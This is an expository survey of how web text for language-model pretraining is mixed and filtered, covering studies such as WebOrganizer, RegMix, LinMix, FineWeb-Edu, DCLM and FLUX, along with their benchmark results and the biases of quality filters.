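Common Crawl supplies most of the text in open training sets, and removing it hurt performance most in the Pile experiment. But it contains hospital advice, shop listings, news reports and arguments between strangers, so removing it all at once can't show which kinds of page were useful. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted Common Crawl pages into kinds with a tool they called WebOrganizer, then searched for the proportions that gave the best test scores.

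### How WebOrganizer sorts pages and finds a mixture

The team started with a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens and reduced it to 200 billion by applying basic filtering rules and removing duplicates. They then labeled each page with one of 24 topics, such as health or travel, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. Topic and format were nearly independent.

The category definitions affect how to read the results. Reddit threads count as comment sections, while Quora and Stack Exchange count as question-and-answer forums. "News article" covers only journalists' reports on current events; editorials, profiles and long reads count as "nonfiction writing". Wikipedia pages are "knowledge articles", and recipes are tutorials.

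Like the builders of FineWeb-Edu, Wettig and colleagues trained a small classifier to copy a large model's labels. Their classifier had 140 million parameters, and the large model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They trained the classifier first on a million pages labeled by a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labeled by the large one. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time.

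To find a good mixture, the team adapted a published method called RegMix:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 24 topics and trained a model with 50 million parameters on each, for 1 billion tokens.
2. They measured each small model's loss on the correct answers to questions from a benchmark. Models this small do little better than guessing on many multiple-choice tests, so their accuracy would reveal very little.
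3. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the loss from the 24 topic shares.
4. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. No topic could exceed 6.5 times its natural share, because the final model would use about 30 of the 200 billion tokens and a higher share could mean repeating pages.
5. They trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of the chosen mixture.

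They repeated the search for formats. The 512 small models took about 360 hours of processor time, roughly as much as two of the final models. The team held back 50 mixtures to check the regression, and the predicted and actual rankings of those mixtures had a correlation of between 0.86 and 0.94.

The team combined the two searches by multiplying the topic and format weights. In the mixture for both benchmarks, home and hobby pages have 1.9 times their natural share and question-and-answer forums have 3.5 times theirs. If the plumber's reply about the dripping tap appeared on a question-and-answer forum, pages like it would be between six and seven times as common as before.

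### The best mixture for each benchmark

Wettig and colleagues searched for mixtures of topics that would improve scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The best topics for the two tests had little in common. For MMLU, science and technology rose from 4.1% of the text to 26.3%, history from 2.3% to 6.7%, and health from 6.5% to 14.0%. For HellaSwag, science and technology fell to 2.3%, while home and hobbies rose from 5.9% to 16.5% and fashion and beauty doubled to 4.8%.

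The table shows the share of tokens, in percent, for ten of the formats. The last two columns give the shares in the text that two popular quality filters select from the same corpus.

| Format | Natural share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
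| News article | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

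Tutorials and academic writing gained the most. Academic writing came close to the limit of 6.5 times its natural share, so the search might have chosen more of it if the corpus had contained more. The result for tutorials agrees with the poor HellaSwag scores of models trained on the Common Pile, which contains few tutorials. However, many of HellaSwag's questions come from WikiHow articles, which WebOrganizer labels as tutorials, so some of the benefit may come from training on text that resembles the test. Reweighting formats for both benchmarks also raised the score on PIQA, the test of physical tasks, from 71.3 to 74.1, which suggests that the benefit extends at least a little beyond HellaSwag.

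The share of news articles fell by half in the mixture for MMLU and by about two-thirds in the mixture for both benchmarks. This suggests that a typical crawl has more news than a model needs for these two tests, neither of which covers current events. News may still be useful for a model that has to answer questions about an election. The best mixture depends on the test for other kinds of page too. The share of entertainment pages rose sharply only in the mixture for Natural Questions, the set of real search queries.

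The share of question-and-answer forums tripled in the mixture chosen for MMLU, while the share of comment sections barely changed. Both kinds of page contain informal writing by ordinary users, so informality alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Forum pages may help because they have the same question-and-answer structure as an exam, and they may also contain more explanation per token. Wettig and colleagues did not test these explanations. They also did not vary the share of forums while holding every other format fixed, so the evidence for forums comes entirely from the regression. The regression had little data on forums, which were very rare in most of the 512 trial mixtures.

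### What reweighting did to the scores

The table shows the final models' average results on nine benchmarks, except in the last column, which shows their average on Core, a different set of 22 benchmarks.

| Text used for training | Average of nine | MMLU | HellaSwag | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 51.6 | 30.3 | 57.5 | 26.1 |
| Best mixture for MMLU | 53.0 | 33.2 | 54.1 | 26.4 |
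| Best mixture for HellaSwag | 53.9 | 30.2 | 61.4 | 27.2 |
| Best mixture for both | 54.6 | 32.7 | 60.1 | 28.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter and mixture | 56.2 | 34.2 | 62.5 | 29.8 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 33.4 | 59.0 | 29.4 |
| DCLM filter and mixture | 56.1 | 33.8 | 63.1 | 30.2 |

Reweighting raised the average score from 51.6 to 54.6, even though the team picked pages at random within each kind rather than judging them individually. The mixture optimized for MMLU lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.4 points relative to the natural mixture, and the mixture optimized for HellaSwag did not improve the MMLU score.

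The mixture for both benchmarks beat the FineWeb-Edu filter by 54.6 to 54.2, but the filter won on Core by 29.1 to 28.2. The team trained each model only once. If single benchmarks vary independently between runs by as much as 2 points, as some did in *DataDecide*, the difference between two nine-benchmark averages would have a standard deviation of nearly 1 point. On this evidence, the two methods are about equally good, but the 3-point gain over the natural mixture is probably real.

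Using a filter and a mixture together worked better than using either alone. The mixture set how many tokens each kind of page supplied, and the filter picked the best pages within each kind. With FineWeb-Edu as the filter, adding the mixture raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2, mostly because it corrected the filter's weakness on common sense. The HellaSwag score rose from 56.0, which was below the natural mixture's score, to 62.5.

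### Whether quality belongs to the kind of page or the page itself

A filter that scores pages individually also changes the mix of page types. FineWeb-Edu, which rates pages by educational value, raises the share of knowledge articles to more than four times that in the unfiltered data and cuts the share of comment sections by about half. The DCLM filter, whose examples of good text include forum answers and chatbot conversations, raises the share of comment sections by half and nearly triples that of creative writing. Some of each filter's benefit might come from these shifts alone.

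To measure how much of each filter's gain came from its mix of topics and formats, Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions each filter produced but filled them with randomly chosen pages. The mixture copied from FineWeb-Edu averaged 53.8, which is 2.2 points above the natural mixture and 84% of the filter's own 2.6-point gain. The mixture copied from the DCLM filter averaged 52.8, which recovered only 35% of that filter's 3.5-point gain.

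On this evidence, FineWeb-Edu works largely by choosing the right kinds of page, while the DCLM filter works more by choosing good pages within each kind. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the DCLM filter may detect differences that WebOrganizer doesn't record, such as spelling mistakes or factual errors.

The contrast between 84% and 35% is less decisive than its size suggests, because the two copied mixtures scored only 1 point apart, and a 1-point change in the FineWeb-Edu copy's score would move its figure by almost 40 percentage points. The gap is also much smaller on MMLU alone, where the copies recovered 73% and 56% of the gains. The results from combining filters with mixtures are easier to interpret. With the proportions of topics and formats fixed, choosing pages with either filter instead of at random added about 1.5 points. Quality depends on both the kind of page and the individual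 page, so a developer who discards all comment sections or keeps all academic writing would lose some of the benefit.

### Mixture studies from 2026

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains that these searches assume a mixture that beats others on a small model will also beat them on a large one. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested this assumption with WebOrganizer's 24 topics by training small and large models on the same mixtures. The rankings of mixtures from trial models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from 1-billion-parameter models. For trial models with 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. The team also found that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds of page. About 75 trials were enough for 24 topics, compared with the 512 that Wettig and colleagues used.

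Chen and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each task:

predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ),

where each *p* is a topic's share of the training tokens and the program estimates *c* and the *a* values from the trial models. A topic with a lower *a* reduces the loss more. If the developer wants *R* training tokens and a topic has *N* tokens available, the rule that no page may appear more than *k* times limits the topic's share to *kN/R*.

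This limit on repetition changed the best mixture considerably. As the team allowed more repetition, the share of software development rose and that of literature fell. Chen and colleagues concluded that literature got a larger share under tight limits mainly because the more useful topics had run out. A kind of page can therefore have a high weight in a published mixture because the developer had too little of something better.

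The team developed this method for the Olmo 3 models, whose published mixture shows such limits in practice. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers used 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages they had. They had only 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, which they repeated about four and a half times to reach 152 billion. They also used their code about three times. They used only 2.5 billion of the 3.7 billion tokens available from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, although encyclopedias are the usual example of high-quality text. Since this was just 0.04% of the mixture, they could have used the whole collection several times while displacing very little other text.

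Chen and colleagues simulated a development process that ended with 64 kinds of text. Their mixtures improved results on downstream tasks by about 12% over natural proportions, and the best one matched the natural mixture's final performance in a third of the training steps. Searching for a mixture of topics worked better when some trial models were trained without certain topics, while searching for a mixture of separately collected sources worked better when every trial model was trained on all the sources. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the best topic mixtures leave out topics that models learn little from, whereas developers have chosen their sources deliberately and all of them are worth using.

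In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) found that the random trial mixtures used in earlier studies all end up close to the natural mixture when there are hundreds of kinds of page and limits on repetition. The trial models then perform almost identically, which leaves the regression little variation to fit. LinMix instead sets nearly every kind of page in each trial to either its maximum share or zero, which makes the effect of each kind much easier to see.

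The team tested both designs on the WebOrganizer corpus, training 1-billion-parameter models on 32 billion tokens. With 24 topics, the design made little difference: HellaSwag accuracy was 56.8% with LinMix and 56.3% with RegMix. They then split the corpus into 288 combinations of topic and format, such as health tutorials. Accuracy rose to 61.5% with LinMix but fell to 54.7% with RegMix, just above the 54.1% of the natural mixture. Precise combinations therefore seem to matter more than broad topics, and earlier studies may have underestimated how much reweighting can achieve. Each final model was trained only once, as in most of this work.

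The LinMix results are also a reason not to read too much into the weight of any one topic. For HellaSwag, LinMix set health, food, home and hobbies, and adult content to their maximum shares. Wettig and colleagues, using the same corpus and benchmark, had also raised home and hobbies and adult content, although few developers would describe adult content as high-quality text. But they had slightly reduced health and food. The studies used different small models and search methods, which could explain the disagreement.

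A poor search for a mixture can also make a model worse. Baniecki and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models on web pages, code and mathematics, and used each method to choose a mixture for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained on the natural mixture solved 21.4% of the problems, compared with 33.7% for LinMix and 13.5% for RegMix.

Model developers now use such searches too. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rounds of about 60 trial models, each with around half a billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, far more training per trial than in the academic studies. *RegMix-D* (2026) describes a method that changes the mixture during training, and reports better results with 128 trial models than the original RegMix did with 512. If the best mixture changes during training, a single set of weights can't fully describe how useful each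 kind of page is.

### Ranking individual websites

Twenty-four topics are still very broad, and training trial models for thousands of separate websites would cost too much. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, avoided training trial models altogether by using 90 that other people had already released. They measured each model's loss on 9,841 websites, using 25 pages from each, and looked for sites where a low loss went with high benchmark scores. For website *j*, their measure is

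γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l)),

where the sum covers every pair of models *k* and *l*, *y* is a model's error on the benchmark, and rankⱼ is its position when the models are sorted by loss on that site. A site gets a high value if the models that make more errors on the benchmark also tend to predict its text badly. The program then takes all the text from the highest-ranked site, then the next, until it has enough tokens.

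The top-ranked sites are mostly obscure. For a set of school science questions, the top ten include two children's hospitals, an animal hospital and several opticians. For PIQA, they include a pharmacy chain and a site about eczema. For SciQ, another science test, they include a mathematics tutoring site and a wedding business. For LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage of fiction, personal blogs and a site about modern novels rank high. For the Core benchmarks, the list includes the British and Australian weather services, a mathematics site for schools and a page of currency rates. None of the top tens for English tests contains Wikipedia, Reddit or a newspaper.

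Models that are good at science questions also predict opticians' websites well, but this correlation doesn't show that those sites are the best training text, because the study did not control what any of the 90 models had trained on. A larger or better-trained model has a lower loss on almost all text. A model's average loss across all the sites predicted its benchmark results nearly as well as its loss on the selected sites did, explaining 86% of the variation in school science scores, compared with 89%. Many of the 90 models also belong to the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Some of the top ten sites, picked from almost 10,000, will be there by luck.

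A trial mixture avoids most of these problems because the researcher chooses the training text and keeps everything else the same. Thrush and colleagues did train new models to test their selection as a whole, and they published the design of some of these experiments in advance. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, choosing text from a raw crawl by correlation beat the DCLM filter on the Core benchmarks, and its advantage grew with scale. This is good evidence that the ranking contains useful information, but it doesn't confirm the position of any single site.

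The advantage disappeared when they started from a pool that others had already filtered and deduplicated. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw crawl, but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered pool, where the great majority were above 0.29. The method therefore had very little basis for choosing among the remaining sites.

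## Filtering experiments at a fixed training budget

After deciding how much of each kind of page to use, developers still have to choose the pages. To test a filter, researchers usually fix the training budget, training one model on filtered text and another on the same number of unfiltered tokens. A filter can then discard 90% of the web without reducing the amount of training text, as long as the remaining 10% fills the budget.

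### Two pages on their way through the filters

Suppose a crawler has saved two pages: the plumber's thread about the dripping tap and an encyclopedia article about taps.

An extraction program processes the pages first. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three popular extractors. jusText keeps blocks of full sentences and generally removes tables, so it would keep the article's paragraphs but lose a table of pipe sizes. It might also lose the shorter replies in the thread. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as prose, while resiliparse uses simple rules that run much faster.

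*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the simple rules used to filter FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The basic ones drop pages from adult sites, pages that a classifier scores below 0.65 for English, pages with too much repetition, and pages that lack common words such as "the". To find more rules, the team compared over 50 statistics on a higher-quality and a lower-quality set of pages, tested the 16 most promising rules and kept three. These delete a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters.

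The encyclopedia article passes easily. The thread might have 30 lines, mostly usernames, dates and unpunctuated replies, with only three ending in a full stop or question mark. That is 10%, so the first rule deletes the whole thread, including the plumber's correct answer.

Removing duplicates affects the article more, since other sites often copy encyclopedias. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a quick way to estimate how many five-word phrases two pages share. The program reduces each page to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and counts two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. Let *s* be the number of phrases that appear in both pages divided by the number that appear in either. Each number then matches with probability *s*, and

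P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

This probability is over 99% when *s* is 0.9, about 77% when it is 0.75, and only 5% when it is 0.5. The program keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster of duplicates, so one copy of the article remains, perhaps from a site full of adverts.

A classifier trained on reference text can then score the remaining pages. The classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline takes only single words and pairs of words as input. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half positive examples from "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for chatbots. They kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. If the thread passed the earlier rules, it has a fair chance of being kept because it consists of a question followed by an explanation. The article is better written but might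 miss the top 10% because it doesn't answer anybody's question.

The educational rating used to filter FineWeb-Edu would probably reverse that result. Meta's Llama 3 70B supplied the original ratings, for 460,000 pages. Penedo and colleagues told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages rated 3 or higher, which contain about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The article would probably pass, while the thread, with a score of 1 or 2, would be removed. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu might therefore learn from the article but not the plumber's answer, and the reverse might be true of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline.

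### RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) tested filtering rules and duplicate removal on small models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 27 and 60 billion tokens. Each step improved the results considerably. Models trained only on the cleaned web pages matched the GPT-3 series, which challenged many developers' assumption that a good model needed curated sources such as books and encyclopedias.

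Li and colleagues compared RefinedWeb and Dolma using models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens. On the Core benchmarks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, RefinedWeb scored 36.9 and Dolma 35.0. RedPajama, which like Dolma adds curated sources, scored 35.3, and C4, an older web dataset, scored 34.2.

FineWeb came from a longer series of tests with models of 1.71 billion parameters. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of the text, with different random samples and starting values, so their averages are steadier than most results in this field. They found that stricter rules were not always better. C4's rule against lines without final punctuation gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but it removed about 30% of tokens. The other C4 rules together did better than this rule alone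 and removed only about 7%.

Removing more duplicates did not always help either. The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the scores. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that was kept produced a worse model than the 90% that was removed. Pages that stayed online for years also appeared in later snapshots, so they were deleted from the older one, and the text that remained contained more adverts, keyword lists and bad formatting. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better. Appearing in many snapshots may be a mild sign that a page is worth keeping.

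To test the educational filter, Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy was higher with FineWeb-Edu, rising from 33% to 37% on MMLU (exam questions) and from 46% to 57% on ARC (school science questions). Training on FineWeb-Edu took 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took about 300 billion with the next-best open dataset. Both tests resemble the material that the filter selects, so they are where one would most expect gains. The team chose a filter cut-off of 3 because it best balanced results on tests of knowledge against results on other tests, such as HellaSwag.

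Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pages from those left after rule-based filtering and duplicate removal. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28.8 billion tokens.

| How pages were chosen | Core score |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 30.2 |
| A small model's confidence in the words of the page | 29.2 |
| Low perplexity for a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers | 29.0 |
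| A language model's answer on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| No further selection | 27.5 |
| Classifier using text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 27.2 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| The fifth of pages most likely to attract links | 26.1 |

Li, Gardner and colleagues later repeated runs at this size and found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 points, so most neighboring rows are too close to rank. The best classifier's lead of 2.7 points over no further selection is probably real. Selecting pages by their links didn't help, which suggests popularity among other websites is a poor guide to training value.

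The choice of positive examples mattered more than the type of classifier. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the classifier's positive examples came from OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five". They scored 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, 35.7 with Wikipedia and 34.7 with pages linked from Reddit. Clear answers to questions worked better as positive examples than encyclopedia articles did, at least on a set of tests that consists largely of questions.

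Li and colleagues also tested whether good filtering makes curated sources unnecessary. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, research papers and code. This raised the Core score by 2.2 points with C4 as the web text and by 1.4 with RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 with DCLM-Baseline. The drop is small enough to be chance. Even so, the pattern suggests that curated sources helped older mixtures partly because the web text around them was poor.

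A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM-Baseline and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the high score, because removing passages that matched MMLU questions left it slightly higher. However, the two datasets differ in their extractors and rules as well as their filters. When Wettig and colleagues applied each filter to the same pages, the resulting models scored less than a point apart on average. Developers still use both datasets. For example, *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on both, with web text making up about 80% of its training mix.

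### Tree-based filtering and FLUX

FineWeb-Edu's small classifier predicts how a large model would rate billions of pages. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google team's attempt to avoid this prediction step. The team grouped passages with similar meanings into clusters, and those into larger clusters, to form a tree. Starting at the top, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 100 random passages from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. With the team's general-purpose instructions, the program kept the whole cluster if the average was at least 3 and discarded it if the average was 1 or less. Otherwise it split the cluster into its branches and tested each one. Gemini read less than 10% of the passages.

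The team then trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from each of three datasets: the Pile, C4 and FineWeb. Filtering improved the average score over eight benchmarks by 1% to 5% compared with random selection. These gains are small (a 5% relative improvement raises a score of 50 to 52.5), but they appeared at every model size, even though all three datasets had already gone through some filtering.

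The instructions given to Gemini affected which scores rose most. Instructions based on those used for FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU scores by 4.5% and HellaSwag scores by 2.4%, while general instructions raised them by 1.5% and 3.8%. The original FineWeb-Edu classifier improved school science scores by 11% but left most other tests almost unchanged. It did worse than the tree method on the two smaller models and about equally well on the largest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because the two methods used ratings from different large models. The C4 results should also be read with some caution because C4 contains only 173 billion tokens, so a filter can remove very little of it without making the model repeat text.

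In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more text by deleting bad lines instead of whole pages. They tested this on models with 530 million parameters. Filtering only by web address and language left 42.4 billion tokens, and the model averaged 41.8 on nine benchmarks. Standard rules that delete whole pages left 23.4 billion tokens and raised the average to 44.2, while FLUX's rules left 27.2 billion and raised it to 45.5. In the plumber's thread, such rules could remove the buttons and menus and keep the answer. But FLUX rejects a page if cleaning removes more than 5% of its words, so a cluttered thread might still be discarded.

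In the main test, models with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. FLUX averaged 51.9, compared with 50.5 for DCLM and 48.8 for FineWeb. It reached DCLM's final score after about 39 billion tokens, using 34% less compute. Its lead on MMLU was negligible (32.1% to 32.0%), so most of its advantage came from the other tests.

This comparison is flawed because FLUX selected some of its text for similarity to the benchmarks used for scoring. FLUX keeps a page if either of two classifiers accepts it. One is DCLM's, and the other learned to recognize pages similar to the training questions of the same nine benchmarks. The team removed pages that overlapped with the benchmarks, so FLUX's lead does not come simply from leaked answers. In the smaller experiments, FLUX was already about a point ahead of DCLM before either pipeline applied a classifier. Its line-by-line cleaning therefore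 probably accounts for some of the lead, but only tests outside those nine benchmarks could show how much.

### What a light filter gained and lost

Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that Google had used for its GLaM and PaLM models. Its reference text was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They applied it to C4 at four levels of strictness and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version. They also trained one model without the *highest*-scoring text. The table gives the percentage change in question-answering scores relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

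| Text kept | Average | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| Best 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Best 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Best 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| Worst 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | −5.0 |

Removing the worst 9% helped most, and stricter filters lost some of the gain. Repeated text may be part of the reason. C4 has roughly 172 billion tokens and each model trained on about 185 billion, so the model with the strictest filter must have trained on its text more than twice.

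The classifier's scores poorly predicted which subjects would benefit from filtering. When Longpre and colleagues ran it on the Pile, it scored biomedical and academic writing low, yet questions on those subjects gained the most from the lightest filter. It scored books high, but every level of filtering lowered the results on book questions. With one run per model and a single dataset of book questions, chance could explain any one of these losses. An unusually lucky baseline is less likely to explain all of them, because it would also have made the model trained without the highest-scoring text look worse, and that model did better than the baseline on book questions. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should measure several aspects of quality instead of relying on one score.

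### Over-filtering

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that models' average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell as the filter on their training text became stricter. Gao trained a classifier to recognize pages linked from Reddit and used it to discard between 41% and 93% of Common Crawl documents. Each 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 gigabytes of the remaining text, so stricter filters did not reduce the amount of training text.

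Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A mild filter removes obvious rubbish, but a very strict one keeps only the pages that most resemble the reference text and discards good writing of other kinds. To check this, Gao measured how much of the surviving text looked like books. The share was steady until the filter had discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Scores on a test of fiction also fell, but only under even stricter filtering.

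The results from *DataComp-LM* seem to contradict Gao's finding, but a comparison suggests that both are right, and that strict filtering works only if the reference text closely matches what the model will have to do. With a classifier trained on questions and answers, keeping the best 10% of pages gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for 15% and 38.7 for 20%. When Li and colleagues used pages linked from Reddit as the reference text, as Gao had, the best 10% scored 34.7, below the 36.9 that RefinedWeb reached with no such classifier. The two starting pools were not identical, so the comparison is rough.

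A strict cut-off can also fail in languages other than English. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports tests on languages including French, Spanish and Arabic. Keeping 56% of the text gave the best results, and keeping only 10% to 20% did worse with every classifier. In Arabic, one filter did worse than no filtering. A cut-off that works for English may leave too little variety in a language with fewer web pages, or the classifier may be less accurate there.

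### Whether classifiers find good text or remove bad text

As described earlier, Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering can raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting the trusted text. They also asked whether a developer with unlimited trusted text would still need a filter. To test this, they used a classifier to select the best 20% of a large web corpus and treated those pages as the new trusted set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% of pages chosen by a second classifier, which used the new set as its reference text, reached 53.8%.

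The filtered text can beat the trusted set because the classifier favors text that is rare on the ordinary web, so the second round also discards the most ordinary part of the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues also tested a method that selects text to imitate the trusted set. The resulting model predicted the trusted set better but scored lower on the benchmark, unless the trusted set was the benchmark itself. They therefore recommend using small, high-quality collections more as reference text for filters than as training text.

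They also proposed a stricter test of quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. This mostly held when the dirty text was web pages with shuffled words, but not when pages were sorted by classifier score. The scores seem to reflect similarity in style and subject more than how easily a model can learn from a page.

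Supporters of classifiers can reply that developers want models to answer questions rather than predict a trusted set, and that the filters improve question answering. This defense is fair for tasks that resemble the benchmarks, but it gives developers much less assurance about tasks the benchmarks leave out.

### Whose writing filters discard

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reconstructs GPT-3's quality filter and uses it to study how scores vary between American school newspapers. The classifier distinguished random web pages from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit with 91.7% accuracy, but its training included no measure of whether a text was true, clear or well reported. A student's careful article about a school board meeting can get a low score because few books or Wikipedia articles sound like it.

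Penedo and colleagues compared how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted text from different communities. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, but worse on Reddit, the message board 4chan and tweets in African American English. The filter that produced FineWeb-Edu also reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel. The discarded pages were not necessarily badly written. A model that predicts a dialect poorly may also understand its speakers less well, though the benchmarks in these studies would not detect this.

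Some of the bias comes from the large models that supply the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subject areas and found that the usual cut-offs strongly overrepresent some of them. Science pages scored among the highest. When they rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, the average score rose in every area. They warn that propagandists could rewrite their pages the same way to get them past a filter. Honest writers with an informal style have no reason to do this, so the filter is more likely to discard their work.

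### Finding more good text in the same crawl

Most of these experiments had more good text than they needed. In the largest standard test in *DataComp-LM*, filtering 15.7 trillion tokens left 386 billion, and the model trained on only 276 billion. The results are strong evidence that selecting better text matters more than having more of it when the token budget is fixed and good text is plentiful. They provide little evidence about what happens when a much larger budget uses up the filtered text. The controlled comparisons also only cover models up to about 7 billion parameters.

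A developer who runs short of data can relax the filter, repeat the best pages or recover good pages that the pipeline lost by accident. Li, Gardner and colleagues showed that accidental losses are large. They ran the same pages through three text extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText), then applied the DCLM filters to each result. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one.

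Average scores don't show that the three extractors find different pages. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports scores of 44.0 to 44.7 for all three, because the pages each one finds are equally useful. By combining all three and slightly relaxing the filter for two of them, Li, Gardner and colleagues increased the supply by 71%, from 386 billion to 662 billion tokens, with no loss on the Core benchmarks. Relaxing the filter with resiliparse alone produced nearly as much text but a lower MMLU score, 47.4% against 50.8% for the combination. The strict resiliparse filter still had the highest MMLU score, at 52.9%, so the additional text came with some loss on that benchmark.

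Extraction matters much more for tables. The team added pages containing data tables to the training text and tested 7-billion-parameter models on questions about tables. The models scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model trained on twice as many tokens without the table pages scored 1.1%. Because jusText had deleted most of the tables, a developer who used it might have wrongly concluded that web tables are worthless for training.

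The choice of extractor can also change which step catches rubbish. Some website owners set traps that feed crawlers endless pages of nonsense. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages from one such trap, so the FineWeb pipeline dropped them immediately. Two other extractors kept the text of the links, and later filters removed it. All three pipelines discarded almost everything from the traps.

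Another way to stretch the supply is to replace the single cut-off with a sliding scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sorting web pages into 20 tiers by quality score and repeating the higher tiers more often, so a page just below the top appears less often instead of being removed. This requires a classifier that ranks pages reliably along the whole scale, not just at the cut-off. Under the same schedule of repeats, the Beam team found its own classifier 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's, judged by loss on general web text. A model therefore needed about a quarter less compute to predict ordinary web pages equally well.

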